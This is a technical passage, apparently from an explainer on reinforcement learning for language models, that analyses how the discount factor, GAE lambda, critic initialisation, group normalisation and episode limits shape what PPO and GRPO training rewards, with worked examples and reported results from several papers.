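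The paper puts more emphasis on stability. Selective weighting cut the variance of the training reward from 0.0885 to 0.0246 in the larger model but raised it to 0.1718 in the smaller one. The paper reports exactly the same variance for plain GRPO at both sizes, which is very unlikely for separate runs, so at least one of these comparisons probably uses a number copied by mistake.

### Pressure to finish sooner

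When the only reward comes at the end of a response, a discount can make the model accept a lower chance of success in exchange for a shorter response. It can't make the model prefer a small early gain to a large late one, as it did in the two-branch example, because there is no earlier reward.

Suppose one way of solving a problem takes 1,000 tokens and works 90% of the time, and another takes 500 tokens and works 60% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the longer method is worth 0.81 at γ = 0.9999 and the shorter one 0.57. At γ = 0.999 the values are 0.33 and 0.36, so training favours the shorter method. The two methods have equal value at about γ = 0.9992.

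The discount sets how much accuracy the objective trades for shorter answers. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, but they are heavily discounted. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 tokens, and a reward of 1 at the end of a 1,000-token answer shrinks to about 0.00004. If the only way to earn a reward takes 1,000 tokens, the discounted objective still ranks that way first, though the signal may be too small to learn from.

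Group-relative methods can amplify a discount's preference for shorter responses. When all the responses in a group are correct and there is no discount, every score equals the average, so the group produces no update. A discount moves the shorter responses above the average and the longer ones below it. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales even tiny differences up to normal size. For two correct responses of 200 and 300 tokens, the scores are equal and opposite, and practically the same at γ = 0.9999 as at γ = 0.999. Moving γ closer to 1 may therefore do little to weaken this preference on problems that the model always solves.

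The direction of the pressure depends on the sign of the reward. A reward of −1 for a wrong answer costs 0.91 after 100 tokens at γ = 0.999, but only 0.37 after 1,000, so the discounted objective favours failing later. At γ_token = 1, adding a constant to every response's reward does not affect which policy is best. Below 1, it can change what training encourages:

| Reward for a right / wrong answer | Return of a right answer | Return of a wrong answer | Pressure on length |
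|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | γ^(T−1) | 0 | Shorter right answers |
| 0 / −1 | 0 | −γ^(T−1) | Longer wrong answers |
| 1 / −1 | γ^(T−1) | −γ^(T−1) | Shorter right answers, longer wrong ones |

In the last case, a model that expects to be right less than half the time gains by delaying its answer. If it is right 30% of the time, the expected return is −0.36 after 100 tokens and −0.15 after 1,000. The problem is worse with a learned reward model. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between its scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the same discount could shorten or lengthen responses depending on where zero falls.

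The sign problem can also return through the advantage if a program subtracts the group's average from a 0/1 reward before applying the discount. Wrong answers then have negative scores, so the early tokens of a long wrong answer receive a smaller penalty than those of a short one. Discounting the reward before subtracting the average avoids this, because a wrong answer then scores the same at any length.

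### Using the discount to shorten reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering are expensive to run, so developers have a reason to encourage shorter responses. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use a discount to do this and ask when it shortens responses without making them less accurate.

Their analysis assumes a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Let p be the policy's probability of success and L the average length of its successful responses. A success after n tokens is worth γ^(n−1), which for γ close to 1 is roughly 1 − (1−γ)(n−1). Averaging over successes gives

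J ≈ p (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

As γ approaches 1, the term with L vanishes, so length affects how policies rank only when they have the same accuracy p. The error in this approximation is at most (H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)²/2, where H is the maximum length. For a limit of 2,048 tokens, this bound is below 0.01 only when γ is above about 0.99993.

To make the result precise, Ayoub and colleagues use Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best available for every discount factor from some threshold up to 1. Such a policy always exists when the set of policies is finite and episodes have a maximum length, because the difference between two policies' returns is then a polynomial in γ. This polynomial can change sign only finitely many times, so the ranking of policies stays fixed once γ is past the last change. By the approximation above, the top-ranked policy must have the highest possible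 accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses.

They illustrate the danger of a lower discount with three policies. The first two always succeed in three or four steps, but the first takes four steps less often. The third always stops after two steps but succeeds only with probability p. The values below assume that the first policy takes four steps 20% of the time, the second 60% of the time, and p is 0.8.

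| Policy | Accuracy | Average steps | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 3.2 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Second | 100% | 3.6 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Third | 80% | 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Without a discount, the first two policies tie. At γ = 0.9, the shorter of the two wins, with no loss of accuracy. Below about 0.83, the third policy wins, even though its shorter responses are more often wrong.

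Ayoub and colleagues infer that accuracy and length need not conflict until responses reach some minimum length, which depends on the problem and the model. However, the theorem guarantees shorter responses only among policies with exactly equal accuracy, which two versions of a large network rarely have. If a much longer response raises accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, the objective favours it when γ is sufficiently close to 1. At any γ that noticeably shortens responses, the objective is probably trading some accuracy for brevity. For a model with 65% accuracy, one extra percentage point offsets about 150 extra tokens at γ = 0.9999 and about 15 at γ = 0.999. Experiments are needed to show whether this trade-off lowers accuracy in practice.

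### The training recipe and its results

Ayoub and colleagues do not discount the response token by token. They count its reasoning tokens, K, and give the whole response the reward

R = γ^K · (correctness reward) + (formatting reward)

All tokens then share this reward, as in the exact gradient. The discount is now part of the reward and credit assignment uses γ_token = 1, so this approach also avoids the bias Hu and colleagues found in group-relative methods that discount token by token.

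The final answer and the formatting do not count towards K. When they did, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes left out tags that the checking program needed or dropped zeros from long numbers. The formatting reward is not discounted, for a similar reason. Ayoub and colleagues note that popular software, including ByteDance's Volcano Engine library, discounts both kinds of reward, so a developer who changes only γ in a configuration file may get a different objective.

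Pressure to be brief can make a model collapse into stopping early and forget how to reason. A KL penalty towards a recent copy of the model, refreshed at intervals, slows this change. Shorter responses also provide less training data per prompt, so where this mattered, the discounted runs sampled more responses, or the undiscounted runs sampled fewer, to keep the total number of tokens similar.

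To choose γ, they first tune all other settings at γ = 1, then lower γ until training accuracy begins to fall. They also derive a formula for how close to 1 γ must be, but it depends on the number of possible texts and gives a value far too close to 1 to be useful. For the main experiments, they tried several discounts and kept the one that produced the shortest responses while matching or beating the undiscounted run's training accuracy. They do not list the values chosen, so another developer would have to repeat the search.

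The two smaller models were trained and tested on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The two larger models were trained on part of DeepScaleR and tested on four other benchmarks. All four models were trained with GRPO.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
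| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
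| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OlympiadBench | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy mostly changed by no more than about a point. The GSM8K and MATH figures are the most reliable, since each averages three training runs with ten evaluations per run. The large gains on the AMC and AIME competitions are less reliable. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain of 5.3 points amounts to fewer than two of them. Where the discounted runs sampled more responses per prompt, the larger groups may have improved training regardless of the discount.

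Separate runs with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K varied γ directly. Lower values reliably shortened responses, and values too far below 1 also reduced accuracy, as in the three-policy example.

The right γ depends on how long the responses are. At γ = 0.9999, a 500-token answer keeps 95% of its reward and a 20,000-token answer keeps 14%. The 150-token saving that offsets the loss of one percentage point of accuracy is 30% of the shorter answer but less than 1% of the longer one. A discount that is safe for short solutions can therefore reduce accuracy in a model that reasons for much longer.

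## Separating the discount from the settings of the advantage estimator

At γ_token = 1, the training objective counts the final reward in full towards every token of a response. But each token's update depends on an estimate of its advantage, and for early tokens that estimate can leave out most of the reward. In PPO, how much it leaves out depends on the critic and on a second parameter, λ (lambda), also between 0 and 1. Lambert's *Lecture 4* lists 0.95 as the typical λ, which means many runs combine it with the usual γ_token of 1.

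### Generalized advantage estimation

One way to score a token is to wait for the end of the response and subtract the critic's prediction from the observed return. Another is to look one token ahead and take the change in the critic's prediction. An intermediate option is to use the next k rewards and the critic's prediction of the rest. Using predictions in place of later rewards is called bootstrapping.

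Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues, averages the estimates for every k, with weights that fall by a factor of λ each time k grows by one. The average simplifies to

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Here V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction before token t, and the value after the last token is zero. At λ = 0, the advantage estimate is just δₜ. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus V(sₜ).

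Take the response "The answer is 42." again, with a final reward of 1 and γ = 1. An accurate critic predicts 0.6 until the model writes the number and 1 after it has written 42, so δ is 0.4 at "42" and zero elsewhere. For a critic that returns zero everywhere, δ is 1 at the full stop and zero elsewhere. The estimated advantages are:

| Token | Accurate critic, λ = 1 | Accurate critic, λ = 0.95 | Accurate critic, λ = 0 | Zero critic, λ = 1 | Zero critic, λ = 0.95 | Zero critic, λ = 0 |
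|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| answer | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0 |
| is | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 42 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the accurate critic, "42" gets its true advantage of 0.40 at every λ. The word "The" has a true advantage of zero, but at λ = 1 its estimate is 0.40 when the answer is right and −0.60 when it is wrong. Six answers in ten are right, so these estimates average zero. At λ = 0.95 they are 0.34 and −0.51, which also average zero. Lowering λ therefore reduces the noise without changing the average, and λ = 0 removes the noise in this example.

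With the zero critic, λ = 1 still gives the right update on average, but with more noise. At λ = 0, the full stop gets all the credit and "42" gets none. The three right-hand columns are exactly what a run without a critic would produce if γ_token equalled λ. Over five tokens, λ = 0.95 reduces the first token's share of the reward only slightly, but in a 1,000-token response that token would get less than 10⁻²² of it. The reward then reaches back about 20 tokens, even though γ is 1.

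Credit would fade in the same way even with a better critic that predicted 0.6 for every text, because δ would be 0.4 at the full stop and zero before it. *TPPO* (2026) states the general rule that, when γ = 1, a change in predicted value ℓ tokens ahead counts with weight λ^ℓ. A token's credit therefore depends on how many tokens pass before the critic's prediction reflects its consequences. Suppose a solution goes wrong 4,500 tokens before the end. At λ = 0.95, the mistake gets 60% of the blame if the prediction drops ten tokens later, but practically none if it drops only at the final answer.

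Schulman and colleagues conclude that γ below 1 biases the update relative to the undiscounted objective no matter how accurate the critic is, while λ below 1 does so only when the critic is inaccurate. This may be why lower values worked for λ than for γ on their simulated walker, where the best results came with λ between 0.96 and 0.99.

### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve competition mathematics through long chains of reasoning. They used γ = 1 and two common PPO settings, λ = 0.95 and a critic that starts as a copy of a reward model. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and responses became much shorter. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not itself favor short responses. They traced the problem to the critic.

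One cause of the collapse was that the critic was initialized from a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished text a lower score. As a critic, it therefore predicts rising values as a response grows, which makes δ positive at many tokens in a row. These positive δs add up, so the earliest tokens get the largest advantages whether or not they helped. Yuan and colleagues infer that this bias favours short responses. Their explanation is incomplete, because a bonus that depended only on a token's position would cancel on average, like any baseline. But the collapse stopped once they corrected the critic's initial values.

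The other cause was the decay of the reward during the critic's training. The critic's target for each token is its old prediction for that token plus the GAE estimate. In a response of T tokens, the final reward has weight λ^(T−t) in the target for token t. At λ = 0.95, that is 0.6% at a distance of 100 tokens. Farther back, the critic learns almost entirely from its own earlier predictions, and information about the reward spreads backward slowly with each update. The policy's advantage estimate relies on the critic at these same tokens.

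Their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), has a remedy for each cause:

- **Value pretraining:** Before the main run, they freeze the policy, sample responses from it and train the critic on the actual final rewards (λ = 1). Of the durations they compared, 100 steps worked best, ahead of 50 and 150.
- **Decoupled GAE:** During the main run, the critic's targets use λ = 1, while the policy's advantages keep λ = 0.95. The critic then learns from undiminished rewards, and the policy still gets less noisy estimates.

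### Making λ depend on the length of the response

A fixed λ of 0.95 makes the policy rely on the critic for nearly all of a long response. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a follow-up from the same company, ByteDance, keep both remedies and set the policy's λ separately for each response of length l:

λ_policy = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

For a 1,000-token response, αl is 50 and λ is 0.98, while for 10,000 tokens λ is 0.998. The formula gives a λ of 0.95 at 400 tokens, above 0.95 for longer responses and below it for shorter ones. It cannot work for responses under 20 tokens because λ would be negative.

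The reach 1/(1−λ) is now αl, which is still only 5% of the response, whatever its length. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that under this rule the final reward's weight at the first token approaches e^(−1/α) for long responses, or about two billionths at α = 0.05. The rule prevents reliance on the critic from growing with length, but early tokens still get almost all their credit through the critic's predictions.

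Both ByteDance papers tested their changes on AIME, a mathematics competition, with 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Run | VC-PPO experiments | VAPO experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 47 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | No result | 11 |
| Without decoupled GAE | 29.4 | 33 |
| Without length-dependent λ | Not part of the method | 45 |

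The columns are not comparable, because VAPO includes other changes and the GRPO figure beside it comes from DeepSeek. Within the VAPO column, removing value pretraining lowers the score most, and that run collapsed as ordinary PPO did. Three repeats of the full method scored 60 to 61, so the drops are probably too large to be chance.

The 29.4 in the VC-PPO column is harder to interpret. It matches the score of another run in the paper that used λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy, so noise in the policy's advantages may have lowered the score, rather than decay in the critic's targets. The 33 in the VAPO column is better evidence for decay, because Yue and colleagues attribute that drop to the reward decaying as it propagates backward.

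### How close to 1 λ should be

Experiments have given conflicting results on the best λ for the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues tried 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 in ordinary RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and the reward fell steadily as λ fell. They argue that a pretrained model's updates are already stable enough, so reducing the noise further isn't worth the added bias. Yuan and colleagues, using their pretrained critic, found that accuracy was only 29.4% at λ = 1, compared with 41.9% at 0.99 and 41.3% at 0.95. The quality of the critic could explain the difference, since a low λ is harmless only when the critic is accurate.

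Intermediate values of λ may matter too. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that many comparisons set λ = 1 against values so low that almost none of the final reward reaches the start of a long response. Over 8,192 tokens, even λ = 0.99 leaves the first token with less than 10⁻³⁵ of the reward signal. They chose λ ≈ 0.999888, which leaves it with 40%. In two runs per setting on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, this value clearly beat λ = 1.

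The best setting also depends on the batch size, because a larger batch averages out noise but not bias. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO, which has no critic, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In mathematics, PPO outperformed GRPO with 4 or 16 responses per update. With 1,024 or more, GRPO outperformed the PPO version that relied most on its critic (α = 0.1) but only matched the versions with α = 0.5 and 1.5. VAPO relies on its critic even more heavily, with α = 0.05, and its lead over critic-free methods comes from experiments at a single batch size, 512.

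### Methods without a critic

GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the method Ahmadian and colleagues recommend, avoid these problems by comparing several responses to the same prompt. If response i earns reward Rᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the scores are

RLOO: Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (mean reward of the other responses)

GRPO: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Every token in a response gets the same score. If the model answers "What is 6 × 7?" five times and is right three times, RLOO gives each token 0.5 in a right answer and −0.75 in a wrong one. GRPO gives 0.82 and −1.22. Before GRPO divides by σ, its scores are 0.4 and −0.6, four fifths of RLOO's. In a group of K responses, this ratio is always (K−1)/K, as Venkatraman and colleagues show, so the two baselines produce scores that differ only in scale.

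Neither formula contains λ, so credit does not shrink with distance from the reward. Apart from the division by σ, GRPO's scores equal the advantages GAE gives at λ = 1 when the critic predicts the group's average for every token. As in the bandit view, every token in a response gets the same credit, so the full stop gets as much as "42".

Averaging out the resulting noise takes many rollouts when episodes are long. Wei and colleagues derive an upper bound on the ratio of the noise to the size of the true update, and this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks of up to 64 turns. PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 rollouts per update, but the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other with 2,048. They ran each setting only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

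A developer can also combine the two approaches. Venkatraman and colleagues start with the group average as the baseline and shift weight to the critic as its predictions improve. This combination beat the critic alone on all four of their tasks but did worse than the group average on Sudoku.

### When normalising within a group cancels a discount

Suppose a developer discounts each response's reward for length and then computes GRPO scores. If all the responses in a group have the same length T, every reward shrinks by the same factor c = γ^(T−1), and so do the mean and the standard deviation:

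(cRᵢ − cμ) / (cσ) = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

In theory, the discount has no effect. Programs add a small constant (0.0001 in Lambert's code) to σ to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only when the discount is severe. At γ = 0.99 and 1,001 tokens, c is about 0.00004, and the constant reduces the scores in the five-answer example to less than a fifth of their normal size.

RLOO does not divide by σ, so its scores keep the factor c. If c is the same for the whole batch, this makes little difference with AdamW, whose updates barely depend on the overall size of the gradient. But prompts that require longer responses than others lose influence under RLOO, though not under GRPO.

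When lengths differ within a group, the discount no longer cancels. At γ = 0.999, a group of two right and two wrong answers gets these GRPO scores:

| Response | Discounted reward | Score without discount | Score with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Wrong, any length | 0 | −1.00 | −0.86 |
| Wrong, any length | 0 | −1.00 | −0.86 |

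The long right answer loses most of its credit. If one of the wrong answers were a second right answer of 100 tokens, the long answer would fall below the group's average and score −0.46, and training would make a correct solution less likely.

A discount also keeps its effect if the program applies it to each token after normalising. Token t then gets γ^(T−t) Aᵢ, and normalisation does not cancel the discount because μ and σ come from undiscounted rewards. Many PPO programs also whiten the advantages, subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Whitening divides every token's advantage by the same number, so it cannot restore the credit that early tokens lose through γ or λ.

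Dividing by σ also changes how much weight each prompt gets, even without a discount. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, σ is about √(p(1−p)), so the division doubles the scores at p = 0.5 and multiplies them by about 7 at p = 0.98. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves, but this does not change the effective horizon.

### Checking a training configuration

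A setting alters the objective if it would change the direction of the average update even with a perfect critic and unlimited samples. By this test, and leaving aside PPO's clipping, the settings divide as follows:

| Setting | Alters the objective? | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| γ below 1 | Yes, unless group normalisation cancels it | Less noise from late rewards |
| λ below 1 for the policy | No | Less noise, but bias if the critic is inaccurate |
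| λ below 1 for the critic's targets | No | Slow learning of values far from the reward |
| Critic's starting point and pretraining | No | Noise at λ = 1, bias at lower λ |
| Subtracting the group's average | No | Less noise |
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | Yes: it reweights prompts, and can amplify a preference for short answers if γ is below 1 | Similar size of update for each prompt |
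| Whitening across the batch | No | Stable size of update |

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the objective counts rewards. λ and the critic don't change the objective, but they can still change the trained model because they affect how much of that horizon the updates preserve. Bias from a poor critic does not shrink with more data, so a run with γ = 1 can behave much like a run with a short horizon.

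NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's training software, gives a realistic configuration that sets `gae_gamma` to 1 and `gae_lambda` to 0.95 and allows responses of up to 14,336 tokens. With `gae_gamma` at 1, the objective doesn't discount the final reward, even at the first token. But the options for a separate critic λ and a length-dependent λ are off, and policy training starts at step 0, with no warm-up for the critic. Yuan and colleagues saw PPO collapse on long responses under largely the same conditions, except that their critic started as a reward model, which this configuration doesn't require. The same file has options for the remedies, which are to set `gae_lambda_value` to 1 and `length_adaptive_alpha` to 0.05, and to raise `policy_training_start_step`.

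The settings alone don't show whether the critic is accurate. NVIDIA's software logs the critic's explained variance, 1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R), where R is the critic's training target and V is its prediction. A value near 1 means the predictions account for almost all the variation in the targets. If the critic's λ is 0.95, this value can be high on long responses because most targets consist of the critic's own predictions. At λ = 1 it measures accuracy against real rewards, but a critic that has learned only which prompts are hard can still score well. Plotting predictions and advantages against token position, as Yuan and colleagues did, can reveal a bias towards early tokens that a single average would not show.

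## Deciding where the episode ends and training on undiscounted returns

With γ = 1, the end of the episode sets the horizon. For agents (models that use tools over many turns), where the episode ends often depends on limits engineers chose to save memory or time.

### What ends an episode

Some episodes end because the task is over, as when the model has submitted its answer or someone has won the game. Others end because they reach a limit on the number of model outputs (a turn limit), the amount of text (a token limit), or clock time, including the time that tools take (a time-out). The token limit is often the size of the context window, which is the most text the model can read at once.

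A run can limit rollouts in several ways, and the first limit a rollout reaches sets that rollout's horizon. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a run that trained a model to operate simulated apps, with up to 50 turns and 32,768 tokens per rollout. The token limit cut off 0.18% of rollouts on average. But the average rollout took 42.5 turns, so the turn limit probably stopped many more.

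A long task may not fit in the context window. Some systems then have the model write a summary, clear the context and continue from the summary. Others drop the oldest turns. Either way, the model never sees the whole rollout at once, so the training system has to store it as several samples, each with the text the model could see at that point.

### When a cut shortens the horizon

Dividing a rollout into samples shortens the horizon only if rewards earned after the cut no longer count towards actions before it. Take the customer file example again, in which guessing earns 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three turns and asking first earns 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose γ_turn = 1 and a cut falls after the second turn. The return from the first turn then depends on how training handles the third reward:

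| Handling of the third reward | Guess | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Cut, third reward dropped | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cut, third reward passed back | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Cut, accurate critic predicts it | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Cut, critic predicts 0.65 for both | 1.75 | 1.45 |

If training drops the third reward, guessing scores higher. If it passes that reward back to the samples before the cut, asking scores higher, and the cut has no effect on the objective. The training method for Kevin, a model that writes GPU code, also passes rewards back, treating each turn as a separate sample whose score includes discounted rewards from later turns. A critic's prediction can also replace the missing reward, but only if the critic can distinguish the two conversations. If it predicts 0.65 for both, guessing again scores higher.

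With a single outcome reward, a developer can copy the final score to every sample from the rollout. This is especially important for summaries, which become useful only after the context reset. If each sample's score covers only its own turns, training never rewards a good summary.

### Finished and cut-off episodes

No rewards remain after a task finishes, so the value after the final step is zero. If a limit cuts a rollout off, the task could have continued, and the state at the cut may still have value. Training that assigns zero in both cases rewards the model for finishing within the limit.

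Training under a turn limit optimises the right objective if the same limit will apply when people use the model. If the limit exists only to save training time, it distorts the comparison between approaches. Suppose one approach takes 60 turns and succeeds 90% of the time, while another takes 30 turns and succeeds half the time. Under a 50-turn limit, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for unfinished work, the first averages 0 and the second 0.5. A discount would reduce the longer approach's return gradually with each extra turn, whereas the limit gives full credit for success at turn 50 and none at turn 51.

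A critic's estimate at the cut can correct this. If the critic predicts a 70% chance of success after turn 50, training uses 0.7 as the return instead of 0, and the objective again covers what would have happened later. But if every rollout stops at turn 50, the critic's training targets never include a real reward from a later turn, so its prediction is only an extrapolation from tasks that finished sooner. Letting a small share of rollouts run to the end would give it some evidence about later turns. Another problem is that an overly optimistic critic makes unfinished work score better than finished work.

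Group-relative methods have no critic, so they must either score a cut-off rollout as it stands or leave it out. Leaving it out lets a model that is heading for failure avoid the low score by running out of time. *Explore More, Drift Less* therefore gives a rollout 0, like any other failure, if it times out because the model wrote an infinite loop, but removes it before computing the group's average if the server crashed for reasons unrelated to the model. In a second set of runs, on software repair, a crash, a time-out or a missing patch scored −0.2 and a wrong patch scored 0, so submitting any patch always scored higher than running out of time.

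### One reward for the whole task

*EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest undiscounted setup. The last turn has a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, every earlier turn has a reward of 0, and γ = 1. The first turn of a successful rollout therefore gets as much credit as the last.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld) that can take more than 30 turns. Under PPO, the model's entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) swung up and down while rewards stagnated. They attribute this to late rewards combined with shared parameters, since the same network has to explore in early turns and execute reliably in late ones. When they encouraged more entropy in early turns and less in late ones, entropy in the two phases barely diverged. Their remedy, entropy-regularized policy optimization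 (EPO), penalises tokens whose entropy falls outside a band around its average over earlier training steps.

On ScienceWorld, this remedy raised PPO's mean success rate from 38.4% to 96.8% on familiar types of task. But GRPO, with the same undiscounted reward and the same shared parameters, reached 81.6% without the remedy and 83.8% with it, so the late reward alone can't explain PPO's failure. An inaccurate critic, like the one behind PPO's collapse on long reasoning, may plausibly have contributed, though Xu and colleagues did not test this. On ALFWorld, the remedy helped GRPO more than PPO, raising GRPO from 63.3% to 75.8% and PPO from 72.3% to 73.4%.

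### Do shortened horizons distort training?

Many researchers have concluded that a single outcome reward is too little for small models on long tasks, and have added intermediate rewards, worked examples or shorter horizons. *Explore More, Drift Less* argues that the usual training setup causes the problem these measures are meant to fix. Short horizons, few rollouts per task and the removal of hard tasks deprive the model of complete rollouts in which it makes mistakes and recovers from them. Researchers then wrongly attribute the resulting performance limit to outcome rewards.

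The paper names two mechanisms. The first is a missing signal. A group-relative method learns nothing from a group in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. If each of n rollouts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a hard task with p = 0.05, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 34% with 8 rollouts and 81% with 32. Even a mixed group can be split very unevenly. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a single success among n rollouts scores √(n−1), and each failure scores −1/√(n−1). With 32 rollouts, the scores are 5.6 and −0.18, so one lucky rollout dominates the group's update.

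The second mechanism is drift. Interactive environments offer few tasks, so training has to revisit them many times, and the model can settle into narrow habits. Once it stops exploring, mixed groups become even rarer.

The team's method, CANOPY, addresses the first problem by running 32 rollouts per task and keeping the hardest tasks. To limit drift, it takes only one gradient step per batch, applies a light KL penalty towards the original model and pools the loss over all the tokens the model wrote. The reward is 1 if the finished task passes every test and 0 otherwise. CANOPY uses GRPO scores, so credit doesn't shrink with distance from the reward.

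The main experiment trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes and runs Python code to operate everyday apps. Over 90 updates, each with 2,880 rollouts, the share of ordinary test tasks solved rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. The team then retrained the model six times, changing one part of the method each time:

| Version | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5% |
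| Partial credit for each test passed | 77.7% |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 74.1% |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% |
| 8 rollouts per task | 63.1% |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% |

Partial credit did not help, which supports the claim that outcome rewards can be enough. The loss comparison is also relevant to horizons, because averaging within each rollout gives every token of a long rollout less weight, and long rollouts are where the model recovers from errors. The two largest drops are harder to interpret because the run with 8 rollouts per task trained on a quarter as many rollouts in total, and the run with two updates per batch also had smaller, noisier batches. The team trained each version only once.

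None of the six comparisons changes the turn or token limit, so they do not test the argument that shortened horizons distort training. The team used a moderate limit during training because longer rollouts are slow and can fail in more ways. To choose it, they ran the model on hard tasks beforehand and set the limit high enough to cover the rollouts that succeeded. This is a sensible rule for other developers, but solutions that the untrained model never finds may take longer than the limit allows.

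Raising the limits to 100 turns and about 61,000 tokens at test time lifted the trained model from 79.5% to 83.2%, with most of the gains on the hardest tasks. The model could therefore complete some tasks that needed more turns or tokens than any training rollout had. The untrained model gained even more, from 22.8% to 32.4%, so the ability to continue past the training limits did not depend on the training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the same approach with an 80-turn limit raised Qwen3.5-9B from 31.3% to 47.9%.

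The paper's appendix also shows that the scoring of broken rollouts can greatly affect results. Similar AppWorld runs levelled off near 47% before the team stabilised the server, and comparable runs reached 73% to 74% afterwards. When dozens of turns share a single reward, a server fault that turns a success into a failure penalises every correct action in the rollout.

### The price of sharing one reward

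Sharing one reward across turns makes updates noisier as episodes get longer. For example, a model might choose between two options with equal probability on each of T turns, with only the first choice affecting the reward, which is 1 or 0. Training subtracts the average reward of 0.5, so each rollout scores +0.5 or −0.5.

Give each turn its own parameter, the log-odds of one option. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the choice. At the first turn, a right choice gives 0.5 × 0.5 and a wrong one gives (−0.5) × (−0.5), so every rollout contributes +0.25. At every other turn the contribution is +0.25 or −0.25 at random. Averaged over N rollouts,

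signal = 0.25, noise ≈ 0.25 √((T − 1) / N)

The two are equal when N = T − 1, which means 4 rollouts for a 5-turn task and 49 for a 50-turn task. The number of rollouts needed grows in proportion to the number of turns that share the reward. This also holds if all the turns share one parameter, as they do in a real network, because the random contributions add up like the steps of a random walk. But a token the model was almost certain to write adds little noise, so the number of tokens it was uncertain about matters more than the length of the text.

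A discount helps when the decisive actions come shortly before the reward, but does great harm when they come early. In a 50-turn task, γ_turn = 0.95 removes most of the noise from early turns. If the last choice decides the result, the signal matches the noise after about 9 rollouts instead of 49. But if the first choice decides it, the discount shrinks the signal to 8% of its size and leaves the noise from late turns, so the signal needs about 1,550 rollouts to match the noise.

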